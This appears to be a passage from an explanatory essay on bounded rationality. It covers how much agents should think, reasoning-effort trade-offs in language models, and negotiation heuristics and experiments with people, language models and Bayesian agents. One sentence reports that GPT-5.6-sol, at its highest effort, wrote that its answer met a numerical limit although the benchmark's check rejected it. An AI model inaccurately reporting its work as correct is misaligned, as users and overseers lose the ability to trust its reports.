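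Halpern and Pass use the model to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. An agent has to guess whether a hidden number is 0 or 1, with both equally likely. It can read a series of signals, each of which is right with the same probability and takes a little effort to interpret. They conclude that the agent will read a certain number of signals and ignore the rest. For example, suppose that each signal is right 70% of the time, reading one reduces the agent's utility by 0.02, a correct guess adds 1, and the agent goes with the majority of the signals it reads.

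| Signals read | Chance of guessing right | Cost of reading | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.02 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.06 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.10 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 0.14 | 0.734 |

The agent should plan to read five signals, even if a hundred are available. Reading exactly two would be no better than reading one, because the second signal either matches the first or leaves a tie, so it can't raise the chance of guessing right above 70%. An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore stop after the first signal.

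Two such agents can also be presented with the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose two jurors each stop listening once they are 85% sure. One starts out 55% sure that the defendant is innocent, and the other 45% sure. The trial presents two pieces of evidence for innocence followed by four for guilt, each 70% reliable. After the first two, the first juror is 87% sure of innocence and stops listening. The second is only 82% sure, so she keeps listening, and by the end she is 87% sure of guilt. Both updated correctly on what they heard, and they reached opposite conclusions only because one stopped sooner.

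The model can explain in a similar way why people stay with what they have. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older professors who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than new colleagues did. A professor who is fairly happy with her plan may reasonably decide that comparing the alternatives isn't worth the effort, whereas a new colleague has to choose something anyway. Staying with the old plan could therefore have been a sensible way to save thought, but William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, who reported the pattern, suggested several explanations, and the effort of analysis was only one of them.

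Halpern and Pass also use the model to put a value on information that makes a computation easier. Suppose a safe holds a secret number worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and the combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret number, so the standard calculation values this information at zero. But an agent with time to try 2²⁰ combinations would be certain to open the safe if it knew those digits. Without them, its chance would be less than one in a million, for an expected gain of about $0.95. A bounded agent should therefore pay for a hint or a faster method even if it reveals nothing about the outcomes.

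### How well do language-model agents allocate effort?

Developers of language models now let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) varied this setting for eight models on four benchmarks, covering mathematics, science questions, computer terminal tasks and software repairs. When a model solved a task at every setting, extra effort could not have improved the result, but the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though the increase was usually smaller. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24 on the software repairs and by a factor of 2.5 on the terminal tasks.

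More effort also didn't always produce a better result. When GPT-5.6-sol went from the second-highest setting to the highest on the terminal tasks, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. Some of this was luck, since each task had only one run per setting. In a follow-up test with repeated runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. On terminal tasks that the smaller GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, running it without reasoning took 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at the low setting, and cost 4.6 times as much.

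Sun and colleagues point out that a user who sees a successful result can't tell whether the extra reasoning was necessary. An agent that always thinks hard has the same problem, because it never observes what it would have done with less thought. To learn the value of computation from experience, it must sometimes think less and observe the result.

They found that models couldn't reliably choose the right effort setting from a task's description. A simpler policy of starting at the lowest setting and increasing it only after an answer failed a check worked better. For every model and benchmark, this policy solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models.

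Suppose a low-effort attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability q, a high-effort attempt costs k, and checking is free. Trying low effort first, and high effort only if that fails, costs 1 + (1 − q)k on average. This is cheaper than starting with high effort if q is greater than 1/k. Low effort therefore has to succeed more than about 22% of the time if high effort costs 4.5 times as much, and more than 40% of the time if it costs 2.5 times as much.

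The policy requires a reliable check and the chance to try again. In one of the terminal tasks, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort setting wrote that its answer met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's check rejected that answer and accepted the low-effort one. The baker deciding whether to open her shop can't wait to see if it fails before thinking harder. For decisions like hers, an agent has to judge in advance how much thought is needed.

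Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an agent that uses the wording of a request, and perhaps one quick search, to estimate how much of a software project it will need to read. It then makes the smallest change likely to work, and reads more only if a test fails. They first compared this policy with others on 121 simulated edits, using a combined measure of time, tokens, tool use and files read.

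| Policy | Edits completed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole project first | 100% | 122.9 |
| Search, then read and follow up what turns up | 100% | 22.1 |
| Estimate, then expand if a test fails | 100% | 18.6 |
| The same without the estimate | 100% | 22.2 |
| The same without expanding | 85.1% | 14.9 |
| Cheapest possible successful path | 100% | 11.7 |

Yin and Feng's headline 85% reduction in cost is relative to reading the whole project, which they describe as a deliberate worst case. Their agent cost 16% less than the second policy. That saving came from the simpler edits, where their agent cost over 40% less. On the hardest edits, the second policy cost less because their agent often began with too small a guess and had to expand it. But the guess didn't need to be very accurate. When they reworded the requests to remove the agent's usual clues, the share of correct guesses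 fell from 85% to 67%, but the agent still completed every edit and its cost rose by only 9%.

A test with a real model, GPT-4o, gave a weaker result. On five edits to a small software library, with three runs each, the agent with their instructions used 18% fewer tokens than one told to be thorough and 4% fewer than an ordinary agent. Nearly all the savings over the ordinary agent came from one edit, and on the other four their agent used about 8% more tokens on average. With so few runs, the test gives little reason to expect savings over an ordinary agent that already reads sparingly.

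Planning itself uses tokens, which matters most when the token limit is low. For *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), Nolasque, Grey and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about financial reports under 14 token limits. In one design, the model looked up evidence and answered in a single call. In the other, it first planned its search, then had its answers checked, and with larger limits it could also repair them.

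| Token limit | Single call | Plan and check |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

With 1,000 tokens, the second design nearly always ran out before it finished planning and could start an answer. With 1,500 it had enough for both, and it stayed 3 to 5 percentage points ahead at every higher limit. The same comparison appears in the table of the firm's programs, where the preliminary estimate helped only if it didn't use too many resources. However, Nolasque and colleagues used the same two designs for every question, so their experiment doesn't test whether a model can identify which questions need a plan.

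*The Coupling Tax* (2026) gives an idea of how much that ability could be worth. For a set of school mathematics problems, it compares a fixed limit of 512 tokens for thinking and answering with an ideal controller that knows the smallest sufficient limit for each problem. The ideal controller would raise accuracy by 3.0 points to 68.2% and use 21.7% fewer tokens. But in another test on these problems, the model Qwen3-8B got 87.0% right with thinking turned off, using an average of 147 tokens. A controller that only chose how long to think would have missed the better option, which was not to think at all. (The limits were tight, and with more room thinking might have done better.)

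An agent can also choose what to think about. The agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reasons explicitly about which piece of work to do next. Across three leading models and four benchmarks, it outperformed agents without this step in every comparison at the main budget settings. It also used more of its allowed budget, so part of its advantage may come from doing more work rather than choosing work better.

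All these methods treat each task separately, but some computations would be more valuable if the agent could keep the result. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) reports that language models could recover the ability to count letters by thinking at length, though the computation required rose with the number of letters. This thinking leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model has to repeat it every time. If a task will come up often, the value of computation should include the later computation the agent would save by turning the result into a heuristic.

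## How can heuristics weaken a negotiator?

A slightly wrong rule usually does little harm to an agent acting alone, but in a negotiation the other party can look for the rule's weakness and exploit it. In *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, Larson and Sandholm (2000) accept that an agent acting alone can simplify how it controls its thinking, but warn that any departure from the best strategy can be catastrophic in a game. The parties may then have reason to switch strategies, and the outcome can be far from the intended one. How much a negotiator loses depends on what the other party knows and how well it calculates.

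### Not looking ahead

In the shrinking-pie game, a proposer who offers half gives up $1.25 if the responder calculates. A responder can also lose money by not looking ahead. If she reasons that something is better than nothing, she will accept $0.50, even though she could refuse, propose the next split, and get $1.25.

People who offer half may have failed to work out the game, or they may have worked it out and preferred to be fair. Their offers alone don't show which. Johnson and colleagues therefore recorded what players looked at before deciding, using a method described in *Look-Ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* (Crawford, 2006). A computer screen showed three boxes, each hiding the amount to be divided in one round, and players moved the cursor onto a box to open it, one at a time. The amounts were close to $5.00, $2.50 and $1.25 but varied slightly between games, so players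 couldn't rely on memory. They had a new, anonymous partner for each game.

Someone using backward induction would open the third box first, then compare it with the second, and then compare the second with the first. Most players instead moved mostly forward through the rounds, spending 60–75% of their looking time on the first amount, 20–30% on the second and 5–10% on the third. Crawford reports that 19% never looked at the second amount and 10% never looked at the third. These players can't have calculated the $1.25 offer, which depends on both. Players who looked more often at the later rounds tended to make or accept offers closer to $1.25, but the correlation was weak.

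The researchers then had people play against a computer, after telling them it would play like a rational, self-interested opponent. Later they taught the same people backward induction, without teaching them which boxes to open. The players' searches then came close to the backward pattern, which suggests that the searches reflected how people were thinking. In a further test, trained players bargained with untrained ones.

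| Who bargained | Average offer |
|---|---|
| Untrained people with each other | $2.11 |
| Untrained people with the computer | $1.84 |
| Trained people with the computer | $1.22 |
| Trained people with untrained people | about $1.68 |

Offers to a computer, which nobody needs to treat fairly, were only 27 cents lower than offers to people. Instruction lowered offers to the computer by another 62 cents. In their working paper, Johnson and colleagues concluded that limited computation explained most of the gap between $2.11 and the calculated offer, and that fairness explained some of it. In the published version, they add that theories based only on a dislike of unequal splits, or on returning kindness, can't explain the results, because those theories predict that people would offer the computer $1.25.

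Crawford gives more weight to fairness and the related motive of revenge. In lecture slides from 2015, *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, he attributes the gap about equally to cognitive limits and to responders who take revenge for unfair offers. The exact shares can't be determined from the experiment. Playing against the computer removed both the players' doubts about how the responder would behave and their concern for her, so the 27 cents may not measure fairness alone. Instruction may also have suggested which offer the experimenters considered correct.

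The slides also describe a mixture of players, some of whom treated the first round as the only one, while others looked one round further or all the way to the end. Even a selfish player offers $2.50 if he looks only as far as the second round, so an equal split can result from not looking far enough ahead.

These players were bargaining over a few dollars, but such failures also occur when much more is at stake. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder et al., 2022) examines them in more than 40 years of data from the American game show *The Price Is Right*, where contestants play in turn and could find the best strategy by working backward.

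But a proposer who works out the whole game and offers a real person $1.25 may do badly. Crawford reports that responders in earlier bargaining experiments often refused small or moderate offers that would have earned them money. In the one-round game, a selfish responder should accept almost anything, yet people usually offer 40–50% of the total, according to Colin Camerer's review of the experiments, cited in *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance*. The proposer should therefore estimate how likely the actual responder is to accept each offer.

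Suppose he estimates the chances in the table below, which are invented, and expects to get $1.25 from the second round if she refuses.

| Offer | Chance she accepts | His average result |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 | 30% | $2.00 |
| $1.50 | 50% | $2.38 |
| $1.75 | 70% | $2.65 |
| $2.00 | 90% | $2.83 |
| $2.50 | 100% | $2.50 |

His best offer is $2.00, and explicit decision theory leads him to it because the theory uses the probabilities he actually believes. "Offer half" earns him 33 cents less than that, but 50 cents more than offering $1.25, which would be right only if he were sure that the responder cares only about money and calculates as well as he does.

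### Setting the wrong reservation value

The woman selling her car has a firm offer of $4,000 from a dealer. Suppose the offer will stay open, and for $100 she can advertise for another week, with an even chance of finding someone who will pay $5,000. Her reservation value is then the value of waiting, ½ × $5,000 + ½ × $4,000 − $100 = $4,400. If she follows the natural rule of accepting anything better than the dealer's offer and takes $4,200, she gives up $200 on average. She makes the same mistake as the responder who accepted $0.50, comparing the offer with what happens if she never finds another deal and leaving out what she could do next.

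Other rules have no connection with her alternatives. Suppose she refuses anything below 80% of her asking price. If she asks for $6,000, her limit is $4,800, and she will turn away a buyer who offers $4,600. If she asks for $4,500, her limit is $3,600, which is less than the dealer would pay.

Her limit may also move towards a number that someone else mentions, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested it in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987). They had students and estate agents visit a house and gave them information packets that differed only in the asking price. Agents who saw a price of $83,900 valued the house about $7,400 higher than agents who saw $65,900. Each extra dollar on the asking price added about 41 cents to agents' valuations and about 48 cents to students'. The lowest offer participants said they would accept if they were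 selling the house also rose with the asking price.

The agents may still have been rational. Sellers usually know something about their houses, so an asking price is evidence of value. An agent could reasonably give it a weight of 41% if she thought it only somewhat less reliable than everything else she had seen. The agents weren't bargaining, so the experiment shows that the asking price affected their limits, but not that it cost them money.

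A negotiator who names a number benefits if it influences the other side. Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler, in *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), ran three experiments in which people played buyers and sellers. Whichever side made the first offer got the better price on average. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on the first side's alternatives or reservation value, or on its own target price.

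Suppose a buyer opens at $3,000 and the car seller lets her limit move 40% of the way from $4,400 towards his offer, to $3,840. She may now accept $3,900 from him when the dealer would have paid $4,000. She can protect herself by calculating her limit and writing it down before she hears any offer. The calculation involves only two possible outcomes and takes a minute.

She shouldn't ignore everything the buyer says. If he points out a cracked cylinder head, the dealer may find it too, so her fallback is worse than she thought and she should recalculate it. A low offer without a reason is much weaker evidence about what the dealer or the next buyer will pay.

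### Being predictable

A seller whose goods cost him 60 always opens at 80 and then agrees to split the difference. If the buyer opens at b, the price is (80 + b)/2. A buyer who opens at 60 pays 70, which gives the seller a profit of 10. If she values the goods at 100, she gains 30.

Now suppose that she knows his rule, and that he deals in whole numbers and never sells without a profit. She opens at 42 and pays 61. The joint gain, her value minus his cost, is 40, and she takes 39 of it. Every unit she takes off her opening bid lowers the price by half a unit, and she gives up nothing. A rule of matching her concessions one for one would have the same weakness, because equal steps from 80 and 42 also meet at 61.

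The seller already avoids losses by refusing to sell without a profit. If he split every difference, the buyer could open at zero and pay 40, and he would lose 20 on the sale. He can protect himself further by raising his minimum price, but he will then lose some customers. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 60 and 100 and every buyer knows his rule.

| Minimum price | Share of buyers who buy | Profit on each sale | Average profit per buyer |
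|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −20 | −20 |
| 61 | 97.5% | 1 | about 1 |
| 70 | 75% | 10 | 7.5 |
| 80 | 50% | 20 | 10 |

With a minimum of 80, the seller no longer bargains and charges a fixed price. A minimum of 70 earns him three quarters of that profit and still lets him sell to buyers who value the goods between 70 and 80. Either minimum requires one comparison per sale.

If few buyers know his rule, he may not need a higher minimum. Suppose one buyer in ten knows it and the others open at 60. With a minimum of 61, his average profit is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, so being predictable costs him 0.9 per sale. The risk is even lower for someone selling a single car to a stranger. A shopkeeper whose customers talk to each other should expect the share of informed buyers to grow, and can check for this by recording opening bids. If the bids fall from around 60 to around 45, buyers have probably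 discovered the rule.

Knowing a negotiator's rule doesn't always help the other party. In the shrinking-pie game, everyone can predict the calculated offer of $1.25, but a selfish responder gains nothing from knowing it in advance. Calculating doesn't guarantee safety either, since the program in the coin game became easier to exploit when it recalculated its strategy. The split-the-difference rule is vulnerable because the buyer's own bid sets the price. The seller could have discovered this by working out once, rather than in every negotiation, what a buyer who knew the rule would do.

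### Thinking about the wrong problem

A negotiator can also lose by spending limited thinking time on the wrong problem. In Larson and Sandholm's main example, two delivery companies, each with its own parcels and vehicles, have until a deadline to plan their routes. They might drive fewer miles if they pooled their parcels and vehicles, so there are three planning problems, one for each company alone and one for both together. Neither company can solve any of them exactly in the time available, so each runs an anytime program and uses the best plans it has at the deadline.

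In each period, a company runs its program on one of the three problems. Computing is free, but the number of periods is limited. At the deadline, one company makes a single offer to pool their work using its joint plan and pay the other a stated amount. If the other refuses, each company uses the plan it found for itself. A company's fallback therefore depends on the work it has put into its own problem, and working on the joint plan leaves less time for that.

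Suppose the plans have the following values, which are invented, and both companies know them in advance.

| Hours of computing | Value of a company's own plan | Value of the joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 35 | 75 |
| 3 | 38 | 85 |
| 4 | 40 | 90 |

They have four hours, and Ash Deliveries will make the offer to Birch Deliveries. Larson and Sandholm prove that a company in Birch's position should work only on its own problem and accept any offer at least as good as its own plan. This is best whatever Ash does, because any deal would use Ash's joint plan, not one made by Birch. After four hours, Birch has a fallback of 40.

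If Ash spends all four hours on the joint plan, the plan is worth 90, and Ash offers Birch 40 and keeps 50. If Ash works only on its own plan, it gets 40. If a manager divides the time evenly to be prudent, the joint plan is worth 75, which leaves Ash 35 after it pays Birch, and Ash's own plan is also worth 35. Ash therefore gets less than it would by spending all its time on either plan. Larson and Sandholm prove that the proposer can't gain by dividing its time when both companies know how much each hour will improve each plan.

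Birch might instead follow the rule "work on the joint plan, because that is where the savings are". After four hours its own plan is still worth only 20. If Ash knows about this habit, it offers 20 and keeps 70, so Birch gets half of what it could have had. But neither company can see what the other is computing. If Ash assumes that Birch has worked on its own plan, it offers 40 anyway, and Birch loses nothing by its mistake. When Birch does work on its own plan, it spends the four hours on routes that nobody will drive, and their only effect is to raise Ash's offer from 20 to 40.

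The advice not to divide time no longer holds when the companies are uncertain how good their plans will be. Suppose Birch's own plan is equally likely to be worth 30 or 50. If Ash spends all its time on the joint plan, it averages 40 whether it offers Birch 30 or 50. If Ash instead spends three hours on the joint plan and one on its own, then offers 30, it averages 42.5. There is an even chance that Birch accepts, which leaves Ash with 55. If Birch refuses, Ash uses its own plan, which is worth 30.

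Ash can do better still by first studying Birch's problem. Suppose an hour of study would reveal which plan Birch will find. If it is the one worth 30, Ash spends its remaining three hours on the joint plan, offers Birch 30 and keeps 55. If it is the one worth 50, a joint plan would leave Ash only 35, so Ash works on its own plan and gets 38. The average is 46.5. A rule such as "never spend time on the other side's problem" would leave Ash with 4 less on average.

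Larson and Sandholm's algorithm finds the best sequence in general by working backward from the deadline through every combination of results the proposer might have reached. If each step on each problem has two possible results, their upper limit on the running time grows as 8 to the power of T², where T is the number of periods. For four periods, that is about 280 trillion. Planning the best use of limited computing time can therefore take far more computing time than the companies have.

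If a coin toss at the deadline decides who makes the offer, each company needs both a good joint plan and a good fallback. With the table's known values, two companies that work only on the joint plan average 45, since the winner of the toss keeps 70 and the loser gets 20. But either one could raise its average to 47.5 by moving an hour to its own plan. If both work only on their own plans, each gets 40, and neither can gain by changing alone. The heuristic "secure your own position first" can therefore keep both companies at 40, although both would average 45 if they could trust each other to work on the joint plan.

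In this model, the companies can't make offers before the deadline. *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* (Larson and Sandholm, 2002) removes that restriction. In each period, both companies compute for one step, then one makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses, and they take turns proposing. This gives them vastly more possible strategies, but in equilibrium they generally still compute without making offers until the deadline, when the company whose turn it is makes a single offer.

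The companies wait because an early offer reveals too much. Suppose Birch offers Ash 45 to use a joint plan that Ash knows to be worth 90. Ash can infer that Birch's fallback, its own plan, is worth 45 or less, because Birch wouldn't make the offer otherwise. If Ash will make the last offer, it can refuse now and use this information to offer Birch less later. A friendly early proposal to get the talks moving can therefore weaken the company that makes it. However, the companies may agree sooner if every plan stops improving before the deadline.

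The same holds when the companies have different deadlines, except that the last offer comes at the earlier deadline. The company with more time has an advantage, because it can keep improving its own plan if the talks fail. But having the turn to propose when the first deadline arrives may be a larger advantage. In the bargaining game with private deadlines described earlier, by contrast, the side with the earlier deadline concedes everything.

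These are mathematical results about companies that reason perfectly about how to use their limited computers, and Larson and Sandholm didn't test them on real negotiators. They acknowledge that even keeping its beliefs about the other side up to date may take too much computation for a limited agent. In some settings, the agent can do the analysis before the negotiation begins and store the resulting policy. A company that knows it won't make the last offer needs even less analysis, because it can do no better than to work on its own plan until the deadline.

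## What has extra calculation gained in measured negotiations?

Larson and Sandholm's delivery companies gained from planning their computation well, but only in theory. Several recent experiments measure such gains, mostly with language models, because researchers can switch a model's reasoning on or off and record how much computation it uses.

A negotiator can gain by increasing the deal's total value or by taking a larger share of it. Suppose the woman selling her car should accept no less than $4,400, and a buyer would pay up to $5,000. A sale is worth $600 to the two of them together, and the price determines only how they divide it. If she also has winter tyres worth $50 to her and $200 to him, including them raises the total to $750. More thinking might lead her to offer the tyres, or it might get her a higher price, but the buyer loses exactly what she gains from a higher price.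 An experiment that measures only the total won't detect that gain.

### Three games with reasoning on and off

Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, had language models play three negotiation games, with and without written reasoning before each message. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a few items that they value differently. Each can send five messages, then secretly submits a list of the items it wants. If the lists are compatible, each player scores the value of its items. Otherwise both score zero. The players had to maximize their own scores in half of the 40 games and their combined score in the other half.

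In one example, two players divide a book, two hats and two balls. The first player values the book at 0, each hat at 1 and each ball at 4, and the second values them at 6, 1 and 1. They agree that the first will take both balls and a hat, for 9 points, and the second will take the book and the other hat, for 7. Their total of 16 is the highest possible.

In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid of scattered letters, and the two must move the letters until their grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, the players must agree on which items to keep in a sinking balloon without exceeding a weight limit, and neither knows how much the other values each item.

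The scores measure how well the pair did together. Suppose the second player in the example took everything, for 10 points. This result would score 10/16, or 62.5%, in the cooperative version of the game. It would score 100% in the competitive version, because that version measures only whether one player could have gained without the other losing, and the second player values every item. The balloon game does penalize unequal results. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two players' results, each taken as a percentage of the best that player could have had. A pair with results of 100% and 20% scores 33%, while a pair with 60% each scores 60%.

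Hakimov and colleagues multiplied these quality scores by the share of games the models finished without breaking the rules, which gave an overall score out of 100. The results below are averages over the three games in English, German and Italian.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4 | 90.5 | +29.1 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 | +24.0 |
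| Qwen-3 80B | 19.0 | 75.0 | +56.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 | −20.6 |

For Qwen-3 and Llama, the reasoning version is a separately trained model, so some of the difference may come from the training. In the English Deal or No Deal games, Llama's reasoning version often submitted its list before the players had agreed on anything.

In the headline result, reasoning improved GPT-5's performance by 31.4% and raised its cost by nearly 400%. The 31.4% is a difference in points, and the improvement relative to the score without reasoning is 51%. The cost increase is less clear, because the abstract's figure of nearly 400% would make reasoning almost five times as expensive, while the body of the paper says it cost almost four times as much, an increase of nearly 300%.

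### What the reasoning improved

GPT-5 gained 55 points from reasoning in Deal or No Deal, 24 in Clean Up and 15 in the balloon game, averaged over the three languages. Claude 4 gained 8, 8 and 56 points in the same games, so its largest gain came in the balloon game, where GPT-5 gained least.

Much of GPT-5's gain from reasoning in Deal or No Deal came from avoiding a simple mistake. Without reasoning, its two copies would often agree on a division and then submit lists that didn't match it. This prevented a deal in 23 of the 40 English games without reasoning, but only two with it. In the competitive English games, the copies submitted compatible lists 95% of the time with reasoning and 28% without. When the lists were compatible, the average quality score works out at about 93 in both cases, so reasoning led to many more deals but hardly improved their quality.

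A rule such as "submit exactly the division you last agreed on" takes almost no computation and might have prevented many of these failures. Hakimov and colleagues didn't test one, but they cite Xia and colleagues (2024), who had a fixed program choose the prices while a language model wrote the messages. This substantially increased both the number of completed deals and the profit.

Reasoning also made GPT-5 disclose less about its preferences. In the competitive English games, it revealed its exact values in four games without reasoning and in none with it. In five of the games with reasoning, it disclosed no preferences. Disclosing less might have won it a larger share against a different opponent, but the scores would not have reflected it.

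### How large do the stakes have to be?

We can turn the two headline figures into a break-even condition. Let V be what a perfect result is worth to both players together, and let c be what the negotiation costs them without reasoning. If money is proportional to the score, reasoning adds 0.314V. If it makes the negotiation four times as expensive, it adds 3c to the cost, so it repays itself when

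0.314V > 3c, or V > 9.6c.

If reasoning makes the negotiation five times as expensive, V must be more than 12.7c. If the negotiation costs 5 cents without reasoning, a perfect result must be worth more than 48 cents on the first reading of the cost, or 64 cents on the second. Almost any commercial deal is worth more than that, although the calculation leaves out the cost of delay.

The condition depends on the size of the gain. Claude 4 gained only 8 points in Deal or No Deal, so if its cost also rose fourfold, V would have to exceed about 37c. The condition also depends on how the players divide the gain. If they split the extra cost equally but one receives only a quarter of the extra value, that player needs V to exceed 19c.

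With reasoning, GPT-5 mini scored within 2 points of GPT-5 at a lower cost. Using GPT-5 instead is therefore worthwhile only if a perfect result is worth more than 50 times the difference in cost.

### What happens if only one side reasons?

Hakimov and colleagues used self-play, in which the same model with the same setting plays both sides. They found that two reasoners do better together than two non-reasoners, but did not test whether a reasoner would beat a non-reasoner.

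Self-play results don't show what a player gains by reasoning when its opponent does not. Suppose that two players without reasoning earn 30 each and two with reasoning earn 46 each. If only one player reasons, it might outbargain the other and earn 50 to the other's 26. It might prevent half of the pair's mistakes, so that both earn 38. Or it might notice that the talks are about to fail and save the deal by conceding, so that it earns 30 and the other earns 40. The self-play results would be the same in all three cases, but in the last one the reasoner does the extra calculation and earns no more than it would have without it.

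Self-play can also understate the benefit of reasoning. When two players bargain only over a price, there may be no mistakes to prevent, and if both reason equally well, the price might not change. Self-play would then show extra calculation with no benefit, even if either player would get a worse price by being the only one to stop reasoning.

### People, language models and calculating agents

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that choose their offers differently in a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value for each of the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. Over nine turns in total, the players alternate in offering chips of one colour for chips of another. The other two accept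 or decline at the same time, and if both accept, the computer picks one at random to make the trade.

The researchers recruited 216 people, who played in groups of three for real money. They then repeated each game, with the same chips and values, using groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the other players' values and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain. It assumes that others will accept any trade that profits them immediately, and it rules out values that don't fit their responses. The agent uses explicit decision theory, but considers only one trade at a time.

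Suppose such an agent values red chips at $0.80 and considers offering green chips for ten red ones. It knows only that the other two players' values for red are equally likely to be anywhere in the range.

| Green chips offered | Gain if someone accepts | Chance that someone accepts | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $5.00 | 40% | $1.98 |
| 8 | $4.00 | 56% | $2.22 |
| 10 | $3.00 | 69% | $2.07 |

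It offers eight, which is also better than seven or nine. A one-for-one swap looks fairer and would succeed more often, but would bring in less on average. If both players refuse, the agent learns that neither values a red chip at less than $0.40, which helps it choose its next offer.

Qian and colleagues compared each group's total gain with the largest total that trades could have produced without leaving any player worse off. The last two rows of the table below are averages for accepted offers in the three-colour game.

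| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gain, two colours | 60% | 69% | 42% | 74% |
| Share of possible gain, three colours | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| Share of possible gain, four colours | 54% | 54% | 37% | 73% |
| Chips given per chip requested | 1.04 | 1.77 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| Proposer's gain per trade | $1.21 | $0.44 | $0.33 | $3.17 |

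The Bayesian agents did significantly better than every other group in the games with three or four colours, but their lead over people and GPT-4o in the two-colour game could have been due to chance. A player starts with about 37 potentially profitable offers with two colours, 121 with three and 251 with four. As the number of offers grew, people and language models captured less of the possible gain, while the Bayesian agents still captured about three quarters.

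GPT-4o and people reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and in a survey afterwards they often mentioned fairness. GPT-4o offered more chips than it asked for, and the other players seldom refused. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and received the most refusals.

The Bayesian agents gained more in total because they were better at finding which chips to trade and how many. Their demands don't explain the higher total, because green chips are worth the same to everyone. If ten red chips pass from a player who values them at $0.20 each to one who values them at $0.80, the two gain $6 together, whether the buyer gives six green chips or ten. All three players in a group were of the same type, so the experiment can't show what share a Bayesian agent would take from a person or a language model.

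The Bayesian agents also benefited from assuming that others would accept any profitable trade, which was true in their groups because the researchers had programmed the responders that way. People often refuse profitable offers they consider unfair, as in the shrinking-pie game, so an agent with this assumption would overestimate the chance that they would accept its offers. Qian and colleagues also had to build the algorithm specially for their trading game, whereas the language models needed little more than the instructions written for people.

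Another part of the experiment varied how much the language models deliberated by having a model write down three possible trades and choose among them, instead of proposing one directly. GPT-4o's share of the possible gain went from 69% to 68% with two colours, from 62% to 64% with three and from 54% to 58% with four, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Gemini's results hardly changed with two or three colours and fell from 37% to 33% with four.

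### Rules and calculation in the same market

de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, put different kinds of negotiator into one simulated freight market. Shippers have goods to send, and carriers transport them. Every shipper bargains with every carrier over a price, with six moves each. A matching procedure then pairs them off, with shippers preferring the lowest price they have agreed and carriers the highest. Anyone left without a partner earns nothing, so a carrier that holds out for a high price may lose the job to a cheaper one.

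Nine programs competed on both sides of the market. Four of them show the main contrasts:

- R follows a fixed schedule of concessions.
- OPT2 predicts the other side's limit from the trend in its offers, then chooses the price with the highest expected result.
- ML2 has learned to imitate OPT2's offers, so it uses the results of the calculation without repeating it.
- RL has learned by trial and error, facing one opponent at a time and no rivals.

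A carrier's margin is the price it gets minus a reference price for the route.

| Program | Carrier's margin, balanced market | Carrier's margin, shippers scarce | Shipper's profit, balanced market |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | −$46 | −$62 | $1,094 |
| OPT2 | $84 | $64 | $1,056 |
| ML2 | $99 | $65 | $1,039 |
| RL | $90 | $41 | $1,125 |

As a carrier, OPT2 earned about $130 more than R in the balanced market. R found a partner 93% of the time but conceded so much that it lost money on average. On the shippers' side, the differences between these four programs could have been chance, so the fixed schedule did as well as the calculation. For any one shipment, a dollar more for the carrier is a dollar less for the shipper, so the carriers that earned more were getting better prices rather than creating more value.

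As a carrier, ML2 did as well as the program it had copied, which supports the earlier argument for storing the results of an analysis. RL shows the danger of learning in the wrong conditions. When carriers had to compete for scarce shippers, RL's chance of finding a partner fell from 62% to 16%, while OPT2's fell only from 80% to 69%.

The comparison between R and OPT2 is a limited test of what extra calculation gains. The researchers didn't tune the programs' settings, so a schedule with smaller concessions might have closed some of the gap. They also didn't report how much computation each of the nine programs used.

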